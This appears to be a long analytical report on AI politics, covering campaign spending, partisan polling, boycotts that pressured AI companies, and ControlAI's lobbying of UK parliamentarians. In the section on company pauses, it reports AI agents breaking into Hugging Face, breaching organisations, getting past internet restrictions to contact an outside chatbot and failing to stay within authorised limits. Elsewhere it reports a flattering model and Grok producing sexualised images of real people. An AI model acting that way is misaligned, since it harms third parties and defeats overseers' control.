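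Groups that favour regulation also had failures. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that several Republicans supported by Public First lost. Guardrails Alliance, a newer pro-regulation super PAC, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, and both lost, though one of them, Aaron Flint, was a Republican in Montana in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

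Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, Florida's new governor, who then backed state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids". Both men had to win over voters who distrust AI.

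Money may have more influence after the election, when a bill is in committee and voters aren't watching. Opponents of regulation only need to stop a bill at one stage, whereas supporters have to get it through both houses and past the president. A donor's meeting with one committee chair may therefore achieve more than an advert seen by a million people. Neither group's win rate measures this influence, which will be clearer once the new Congress starts voting on AI.

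Payments to influencers are harder to trace than spending on television adverts. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which can run adverts about political issues without naming its donors. Federal election rules don't require online creators to tell viewers that a campaign has paid for a post. Donors on the safety side also fund video makers, though many of those creators say who supports them. A viewer who sees ten videos for or against AI companies can't tell how many of the creators would have made them without being paid.

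No public data show how much either side spends on influencers or whether their videos change votes. But if paid posts are common, they give politicians a reason to discount sincere posts, just as bots and forged comments do.

### Whether AI is dividing voters by party

A bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate depends on Republican senators thinking their own voters want it. In June 2025, a Pew survey found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast.

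The 2025 and 2026 questions differ, so the results don't show that a gap of about 25 points opened between the parties in 16 months. People can be worried about AI and still think America should develop it quickly to beat China. The 2026 answers may also have reflected feelings about Trump, who had publicly opposed a slowdown. Pollsters would need to repeat the 2025 question to show that the parties have moved apart.

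The size of the gap also depends on what pollsters ask about.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Associated Press, October 2026) | About 75% | About 50% |
| Supports a pause and a superintelligence ban (Common Dreams, September 2026) | 72% | 63% |
| Supports strict AI regulation (Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*) | 66% | 54% |
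| Prioritises protecting the public interest (Fox News (2026), May 2026) | 83% | 77% |
| Wants the US to coordinate with other countries on AI rules (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% |

Republicans and Democrats are fairly close on whether to regulate AI. In the poll on strict regulation, party made no significant difference after controlling for characteristics such as income, ideology and age. But majorities of the two parties take opposite sides on working with other countries. That is a more serious problem for people who want a superintelligence ban, because most of them think it would have to be international.

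Voters have not yet firmly connected AI with one party. Few people in the October poll thought either party would handle it better. In the Michigan Senate race, the Republican candidate backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. A new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican co-chair. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections against rising electricity costs from data centres.

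The politicians most outspoken on superintelligence may change that. In a post, Representative Ansari called for a ban after the midterms, putting it at the top of "the Democratic agenda on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Her post may help persuade Democratic leaders to act, but Republicans can also see from it that Democrats want a superintelligence ban.

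Climate change gives some reason to worry about this. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) examines decades of American news coverage and public opinion on global warming. Republicans became more sceptical after coverage that featured prominent Democrats supporting climate action, and there was less evidence that messages from Republican politicians or organised sceptics had caused the change. On this account, many Republicans formed their views in opposition to the Democrats'. Time-series evidence can't firmly establish causation, but an experiment by the same researchers also supported this explanation.

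Nobody appears to have tested whether campaigns on AI risk have the same effect. A pollster could do so cheaply by describing the superintelligence ban to Republicans split at random into three groups. One group would be told that Sanders supports the ban, another that a Republican does, and the third would be given no name. If support were much lower in the Sanders group, campaigners would have a reason to choose other spokespeople.

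In the meantime, it is safest not to make the cause look partisan without need. Legislators follow their own side most closely, so Republican voters are probably the best people to write to Republican senators. Sharing a clip of Sanders may encourage people who already agree with him, but it may mostly suggest to a conservative friend that worrying about superintelligence is for the left.

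## When AI companies give way to public pressure

Public criticism matters to an AI company when it threatens something the company needs, such as customers, staff, money or the tolerance of governments. Companies don't face voters, so they can ignore a petition that would worry a politician. Since 2024, AI companies have several times changed a product, contract or policy soon after an outcry. But people worried about AI risk mostly want companies to build the most capable systems more slowly or more safely, and there is much less evidence that pressure achieves that.

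### How criticism can cost a company something

Customers can easily leave a chatbot because rivals offer similar ones, often free. In March 2026, Anthropic made switching easier with a tool that imports a user's memories from another company's chatbot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. But most chatbot users pay nothing, so a company can lose many of them without losing much revenue.

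Employees can object or quit, and recruits can refuse to join. Good AI researchers are scarce and can usually find work at a rival, which gives them leverage. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025.

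Investors and business partners can lose confidence in a company under public pressure. Common Dreams' *'Don't Support Bootlickers'* reports that QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to abandon ChatGPT, argues that OpenAI is vulnerable because it is losing market share and its losses are three times its earnings. Such a company has to keep persuading investors that its users will stay. But those investors also want growth, so they may object to a slowdown as strongly as to a scandal.

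A boycott can also hurt a company's standing with politicians and regulators, even if its sales hold up. McDonnell et al. found that after a boycott, politicians refunded a larger share of the company's campaign donations, Congress invited the company to appear less often, and the company won fewer government contracts.

### Bad publicity and lost sales

Boycotts seem to work mainly through bad publicity. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) analysed boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already fallen. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

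Brayden King, a management professor, says the typical boycott has little effect on sales. People who denounce a company often keep buying from it, and others were never its customers. An animal-rights activist who boycotts KFC, for example, probably wasn't eating there. In Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King calls media attention the best predictor of success, ahead of how many people sign a petition or stop buying. King (2011) found that continuing coverage increased later disruption to a company's sales, but that disruption did little to increase later coverage.

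King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had earlier measured how share prices moved when the New York Times covered a protest against an American company. For each of 342 protests between 1962 and 1990, they compared the company's share price over 26 trading days with the price predicted from its past performance and the wider market. On average, prices fell about 1% more than expected. The figure was 0.4% when they left out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as layoffs or a lawsuit.

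Each extra paragraph of newspaper coverage was associated with a further drop of about 0.1 percentage points, so a 40-paragraph article would be associated with a drop about 3 points larger than a typical eight-paragraph article would. Protests about workers or consumers did more damage than other protests. Neither the number of protesters nor a boycott had a statistically significant effect.

These results fit King's claim about publicity, but they don't prove it. A scandal can cause both the protest and the fall in the share price, and the 26 days began well before the protest. The study also left out protests that the newspaper ignored. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors had already made up their minds about them. That is discouraging for AI campaigners, since OpenAI is in the news every day.

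Most boycotts fail even when newspapers cover them. The success rate was 37% in King's 2008 figures and about 22% in a different sample of 210 boycotts described by Kellogg Insight. King told the Kellogg School of Management that established organisations are much better than informal groups at getting coverage, perhaps because reporters already know them.

Boycotts also tend to fade. When Americans boycotted French wine in 2003 over France's opposition to the Iraq war, economists estimated that sales were 26% below normal at the worst point but within 5% of normal after about six months. Other economists later argued that the boycott had no effect, because sales of French wine dip at that time every year. King has suggested that companies might do better to wait until the public moves on.

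### OpenAI's exit agreements and the return of GPT-4o

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week, the company was telling former employees it would not take back their shares and releasing most of them from the promise.

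OpenAI lost little by making this concession, since it withdrew a threat that it said it had never used. A few former employees and a reporter who had documents were mostly responsible for the change. Thousands of people shared the story, but OpenAI would have had to worry about recruiting even if only AI researchers had read it.

Ordinary users played a larger part in the next reversal. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Many users were upset, some because they relied on the old model for work and others because they thought of it as a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Three days after the change, Altman said OpenAI would bring the model back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT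 Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued it.

The visible protest was small. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. People also complained on Reddit and in other languages, so far more than 381 took part. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI could see how many subscribers were cancelling, which outsiders couldn't, and the cancellations may have influenced it more than the posts did.

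The model's return didn't last. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Protest continued throughout, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found 61,846 original posts with the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. This time OpenAI didn't give way, and its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, still lists the model as retired.

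OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had gained some of the warmth people missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. These users were a larger share of paying customers, because OpenAI had restored the model only for them. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even so, most customers had moved on, so OpenAI had less to lose by refusing.

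It isn't clear that the protesters made AI safer. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and the company said that GPT-5 improved on earlier models partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. If OpenAI was right, public pressure brought back a riskier product.

### Google's safety reports and Grok's images

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google that PauseAI had organised, TIME reported. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March, calling it experimental, but published a safety document only weeks later. The signers said this broke a promise to be open about safety testing, which Google and other companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They asked Google to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable and to name the outside bodies that test its models.

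Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It did not accept the timetable. Google published a safety document on the day it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, but this may not have been a concession, since it had done the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think about four weeks before the letter. Journalists had been criticising the late report since April, so the letter may have added to pressure that was already having an effect.

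xAI's chatbot Grok faced a much larger outcry. In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or undressed. Women posted about finding altered pictures of themselves, and journalists and governments soon responded. On 9 January 2026, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the abuse into a premium service.

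Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters who tested Grok that month found that it still often produced sexualised images, even when they told it the person hadn't consented.

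Without the women's posts, governments might have taken much longer to notice. But when the company faced mainly criticism, it first responded by charging for the feature. It went further only after two countries had blocked Grok and a third had threatened a large fine. Sociologists who compared campaigns against companies in the 1990s and early 2000s similarly found that protest helped most against well-known companies when governments supported the campaigners or the media scrutinised the company.

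### The campaign over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose to strike without human oversight. On 27 February, Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said earlier that he supported Anthropic's limits, so critics accused him of undercutting a rival.

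Some customers left at once. On Saturday, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, to about four times the previous day's number, according to Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). This figure doesn't show what share of users left. New downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13%, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51%. Claude then overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

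QuitGPT's numbers are even harder to interpret. Euronews (2026) reports that the campaign's claim of 1.5 million people included those who had only shared a message or signed up on its website. A few days later, the campaign was claiming 2.5 million, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so it would have lost fewer than three in a thousand even if all 2.5 million had stopped using it. By June, the campaign was claiming 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* reports that only 40 to 50 people came to the campaign's rally outside OpenAI's offices on 3 March.

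If all 700,000 people who pledged to join the boycott had been paying $20 a month and had stayed away for a year, OpenAI would have lost $168 million. That is close to the highest reported value of the Pentagon contract, which press reports put at up to $200 million, though they differ on whether OpenAI was revising its own 2025 contract or taking over Anthropic's. Many of those who pledged probably used the free version, so the real loss was likely much smaller.

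OpenAI nevertheless changed the terms over a weekend. On Monday 2 March, it announced new wording that bars the use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Altman conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026).

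Altman wrote that message for his staff before he posted it publicly, which suggests he was at least as worried about them as about customers. Many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a research scientist, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote on X that he didn't think the deal was worth it. The Decoder attributes the change to employees' criticism and users' cancellations. Both happened within three days, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

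OpenAI's concession was narrow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance wording a significant improvement, but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. The wording forbids "intentional" surveillance and refers to existing law, which leaves room for argument over what it prohibits. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's shifting explanations only raised more doubts about its willingness to do what the government wanted. OpenAI announced the new terms before it and the Pentagon had formally signed them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

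Later reporting gave sceptics more evidence. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Black, 2026) describes records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, in which the military asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request shows that OpenAI's customer privately sought fewer limits while the public wanted more, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke its terms.

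Concessions like this can be public relations and still have an effect. King and a colleague found that boycotted companies tend to publicise more of their good works afterwards, which helps their image without meeting the boycotters' demands. The new surveillance wording goes further because it limits what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's systems, provided someone enforces it, which outsiders can't check. Some employees and independent analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the full contract, which would have tested OpenAI's sincerity better than another statement from Altman.

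### Whether pressure changes how companies build frontier AI

None of these concessions required a company to train its next model more slowly or more safely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the dangers of its models, but a new version dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

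Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company's new policy replaces the promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. These give outsiders more information, but they don't oblige the company to stop training if it reports a danger.

Three days later Anthropic lost its government work for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and people downloaded Claude in record numbers. Few of them seem to have objected to the missing pledge, and probably few had heard of it. The Pentagon dispute gave people one side to support, another to blame and a free app to download, whereas the pledge was a clause in a long technical policy. Anyone angry about the missing pledge would also have struggled to find a better company to switch to, since Anthropic's main rivals were racing to develop AI too.

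In August and September 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work.

| Company and time | What it paused | Incident behind the pause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
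| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools | An agent had got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot |

OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies' pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India cites the agent that contacted a chatbot, while the Associated Press connects the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

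Security failures explain these pauses better than public pressure does. The companies stopped only the kinds of work in which their systems had escaped control, whereas campaigners wanted them to slow down all their work. OpenAI also restarted its largest run when it judged its controls good enough, although public concern was still growing. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. Any company whose software attacks other businesses has reason to stop and investigate, if only because its victims could sue.

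Public pressure may still have made the companies more cautious. After the Hugging Face accident, a second one would have harmed OpenAI more than the first, because politicians and journalists were watching for it. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Giving up a release is a much bigger sacrifice than rewording a contract. The test results are enough to explain the decision, but OpenAI might have taken a bigger risk if nobody had been paying attention.

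That possibility is hard to test from outside because a company has no reason to announce that it delayed a product for fear of bad headlines. The lawsuit that four advocacy groups brought against five AI companies in November could help if a court makes the companies hand over internal messages. Messages that discuss press coverage or cancellations alongside the test results would be much better evidence than the order of events.

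For now, the main evidence that companies fear a backlash comes from smaller disputes. Altman apologised for the Pentagon deal within days. After the first protest over GPT-4o, he promised plenty of notice before removing the model again, VentureBeat reports. Brockman backed out of a further political donation after OpenAI employees objected. These episodes show that executives watch public and staff opinion closely, but they don't show how much executives would give up to satisfy it.

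The pauses also show that the lack of a pledge was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do, since the company paused some of its work six months after dropping the pledge. But Anthropic chose which work to stop and for how long, and it could do so without falling behind its competitors. The old pledge had covered a harder case, where safety would require Anthropic to stop and let competitors overtake it.

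### Which demands companies accept

The table lists what people asked for in each campaign and what they got. The judgements of cost are rough because companies don't publish what their concessions cost.

| Case | Main demand | Response | Likely cost | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company | Agreed within a week | Low | Most former staff remained free to speak |
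| GPT-4o, 2025 | Bring the model back | Agreed in three days, for paying users | Low | About six months of access |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Publish safety reports on a fixed timetable | Denied breaking any promise | Low | No timetable |
| Grok's images, 2026 | Stop sexualised images of real people | A partial limit, then a wider one after about three weeks | Moderate | Limits that testers could often get round |
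| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Leave the deal or restrict it | Added limits on surveillance in three days | Low | The contract, with new wording |

Companies gave way fastest when the demand was specific and easy to meet. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o because it had been running the model days before, and it could add a paragraph to its Pentagon contract without giving up the deal. Such concessions are often as easy to reverse as they are to make. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again once most users had moved on, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could agree, without anyone else's consent, to let intelligence agencies use the company's models.

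Google's response doesn't fit this pattern, because publishing a safety report on time is easy and the company still refused to commit to it. An easy demand may make a concession possible, but the company still needs a reason to concede. One explanation is that the letter threatened almost nothing Google needed. It drew little coverage compared with the other cases, and people don't stop using a search engine because a safety document is late. King's research would predict Google's refusal under those conditions.

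Project Maven is the clearest exception, because Google made an expensive concession. It gave up a military contract and a whole line of business, and its promise not to build AI for weapons lasted nearly seven years. The pressure came from employees, who had more power than customers usually do because Google couldn't easily replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on a small number of researchers, so a demand that many of their own staff support might succeed even if meeting it would be expensive.

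Five recent cases aren't enough to estimate a success rate, and because failed campaigns get less publicity, campaigns probably fail more often than the table suggests. Some of the concessions might have come without much public pressure. For example, OpenAI's own researchers had reason to demand the new exit agreements.

The exit agreements suggest that campaigners should ask for concessions that companies can easily make but can't reverse. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by releasing former employees from their promises of silence, but it couldn't take back what they said afterwards. Campaigners could similarly demand that companies let outside testers publish their findings without permission. A company could easily agree to this while the press was watching, and it couldn't withdraw the findings once they were public.

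## How online activity compares with briefings, protest, lobbying and money

The most direct comparison between online advocacy and other tactics comes from Britain, where ControlAI used both private briefings and mass emails to ask politicians to sign the same statement. The statement notes that AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

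### ControlAI's briefings and emails

The fullest account of the results comes from lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclose this conflict of interest. They got much of their data from ControlAI and let it comment on their draft.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings in sixteen months, with about three staff working on Parliament. Of the politicians it met who didn't already support the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent over 10,000 emails, to which the evaluators attribute 5 to 10 signatures.

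That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. If each email took five minutes, volunteers spent 83 to 167 hours per signature.

Three people working 160 hours a month for sixteen months would have spent 7,680 hours on the briefings. That is about 65 staff hours for each of the 115 to 120 signatures that the evaluators don't credit to emails. An hour of staff time therefore produced between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many signatures as an hour of emailing.

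That advantage depends on the assumption that each email takes five minutes. ControlAI says its contact tool takes one to three minutes. At two minutes per email, the time per signature falls to between 33 and 67 hours, which is about the same as for briefings or less.

The figure for briefings is just as uncertain. García Martínez, the ControlAI employee who led most of these meetings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they began in September 2024, three months before the start date the evaluators use. Counting those months would raise the figure to between 76 and 79 hours.

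The meetings also don't account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who didn't yet support the campaign, a 48.5% success rate would give only about 78 signatures. Around 47 politicians probably signed some other way, for example by email or before a meeting had properly started. If ControlAI's staff time produced only those 78 signatures, each took about 98 hours.

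Nobody has tested ControlAI's briefings against a control group. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer did test lobbying that way, in four field experiments in two US state legislatures, and found no detectable effect (*The Limits of Lobbying*). Legislators may be easier to persuade about superintelligence, since many have never heard the arguments, but those experiments are a reason not to assume that the briefings caused every signature that followed.

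### What the hours leave out

Emails look cheaper than they are because a campaign first has to find people to send them. ControlAI has more than 200,000 people on its mailing list, about a quarter of them in Britain. If recruiting each of those 50,000 British subscribers had cost £1 (an invented figure), the total would be £50,000, or £5,000 to £10,000 for each signature credited to emails. By comparison, 65 hours of staff time at an assumed £30 an hour would cost about £1,950. But ControlAI can reuse the list, for instance when a bill comes to a vote, so charging the whole cost to one statement would be unfair.

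Emails may also have helped the briefings succeed. García Martínez writes that the first supporters were the hardest to win. Support grew steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50, after which supporters introduced colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. She adds that emails from constituents made the issue more prominent for MPs. If so, some of the signatures credited to briefings were partly due to the emails.

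Some independent evidence supports the idea that politicians influence each other. Adam Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) reports two field experiments in an American state legislature where legislators took cues from colleagues who had received information about a bill. There is no comparable evidence that emails made it easier for ControlAI to get meetings.

García Martínez also says the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the published counts don't show signatures speeding up. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month to pass 100 by December 2025, then about five a month to reach 125 in early May. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026) still put the number at "more than 125" in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* These counts are minimums, and ControlAI had by then begun asking politicians for a ban, so the slowdown may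 only mean that its staff had moved on to that harder request.

A signature may not be worth much. The signatories ask the UK to keep a promise the Labour government had already made, so a Labour MP could sign the statement without opposing party policy. About half of the Westminster signatories sit in the House of Lords and never face voters. The 32 signatories in devolved legislatures have no say over national security. That leaves about 47 MPs, or 7% of the 650.

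Signing still carried some risk. When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they predicted that nobody would put their name to the word "extinction". Politicians who had the chance to ask questions did sign, which is a reason not to rely only on the message tests in which extinction ranked last. However, they may have responded to the person in the room as much as to the message.

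Constituents can ask for meetings too. If one spends four hours preparing for and attending a meeting with their MP, and has a 5% chance of getting a signature, each signature takes an average of 80 hours. That is slightly less time than emailing takes at five minutes a message. The 5% is a guess, but it is only about a tenth of the success rate ControlAI reports.

### What the signatures led to

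After signing, ControlAI's supporters soon raised the issue in Parliament. In January 2026, the House of Lords held two debates that covered superintelligence, including one on an international moratorium. In a debate on 8 January, a peer urged the government to recognise the extinction threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

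On 18 March, a group of MPs led by Labour's Alex Sobel tabled NC12, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as ControlAI's joint work with Sobel. The amendment (full text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) could have given a minister the power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if the system had contributed to a security failure that threatened catastrophe. The minister would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days, and data centres would have had to practise for such an order.

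Eleven MPs backed the amendment, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons debated it on 16 June but apparently did not adopt it, since its proposer later urged the Lords, in an article for PoliticsHome, to take it up in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, tabled a similar amendment in September. The government rejected the idea that month, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports.

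On 8 September, Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make developing superintelligence a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI drew up the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that ministers would not support it but were considering narrower measures. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill a week later, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach.

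Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law. Its second reading was due on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

ControlAI's role in the bill is unusually easy to establish because it wrote the text. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably not have had this bill, though an MP might have proposed another. The letter is harder to attribute because the politicians who signed it had also seen a week of headlines about Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation from Anthropic on the day Sobel introduced his bill.

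On 19 October, the government did part of what it had said it was considering and tabled its own AI amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models.

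NC12 had raised the subject of AI emergencies on the same bill seven months earlier, so ControlAI could claim some influence. But ministers chose powers to investigate and test, and still refused the power to shut systems down. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, which gave the government a separate reason to act.

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it and that he wanted an agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

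ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham didn't take office until July. His officials may have read the briefing notes, and MPs who had signed the statement may have spoken to him. But the cyberattacks and the institute's letter are the better explanation, because they were recent and he gave them as his reasons.

MPs who study AI now want more than the government has proposed. *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers and Law, covers a Commons committee report that calls for a regulator that could pause high-risk training. The committee had heard from AI developers and former employees.

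### The Big Ask and other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient. Their own figures suggest a less flattering comparison. The table divides the signatures each campaign collected by the months its parliamentary staff worked.

| Campaign | Politicians signed | Months | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-month |
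|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, on AI | 125 | 16 | About 3 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour, on climate and nature | 246 | About 66 | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |

Zero Hour, which relied on pressure from constituents, did about as well per month of staff time as ControlAI did with briefings. Zero Hour had the advantage that MPs already knew its issue, since Parliament had declared a climate emergency before the campaign began, whereas ControlAI had to explain its issue from the beginning. Even so, Zero Hour's results weaken the case that briefing MPs is a more efficient use of staff time than organising constituents.

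The Big Ask campaign is the best evidence that mass contact can work. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs asking for a law to cut carbon emissions every year. In all, 412 MPs, 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It was the first national law to set binding long-term limits on emissions.

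The Big Ask collected MPs' signatures on a motion faster than the table shows. Such motions lapse when a parliamentary session ends, so MPs must have signed within about 18 months, which gives 1.1 to 2.3 signatures per staff-month. But signing a motion commits an MP to very little.

The letters weren't the only reason for the Act. More than 100 organisations joined the wider coalition, and Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005, made the environment central to his party's new image, and backed a climate bill. The Stern Review, a government study of the economics of climate change, came out about two weeks before the government announced its own bill. Mass contact may have worked because the main parties were already competing for the same voters. The campaign wanted annual limits, but the Act set them for five-year periods.

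The Big Ask mobilised about 310 letter-writers per MP, while ControlAI's 10,000 emails came to about 15 per MP, many of which may have come from the same people. ControlAI (2026) reports that by January 2026 about 30,000 people across Britain and the United States had used its tools to send more than 160,000 messages, or about five each. If British users also averaged five messages each, the average MP heard from about three people.

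The 5 to 10 signatures credited to emails came from a small amount of contact on an unfamiliar issue, so they don't show that mass contact fails. The Big Ask had perhaps a hundred times as many people writing, and it campaigned for one law that the government could pass.

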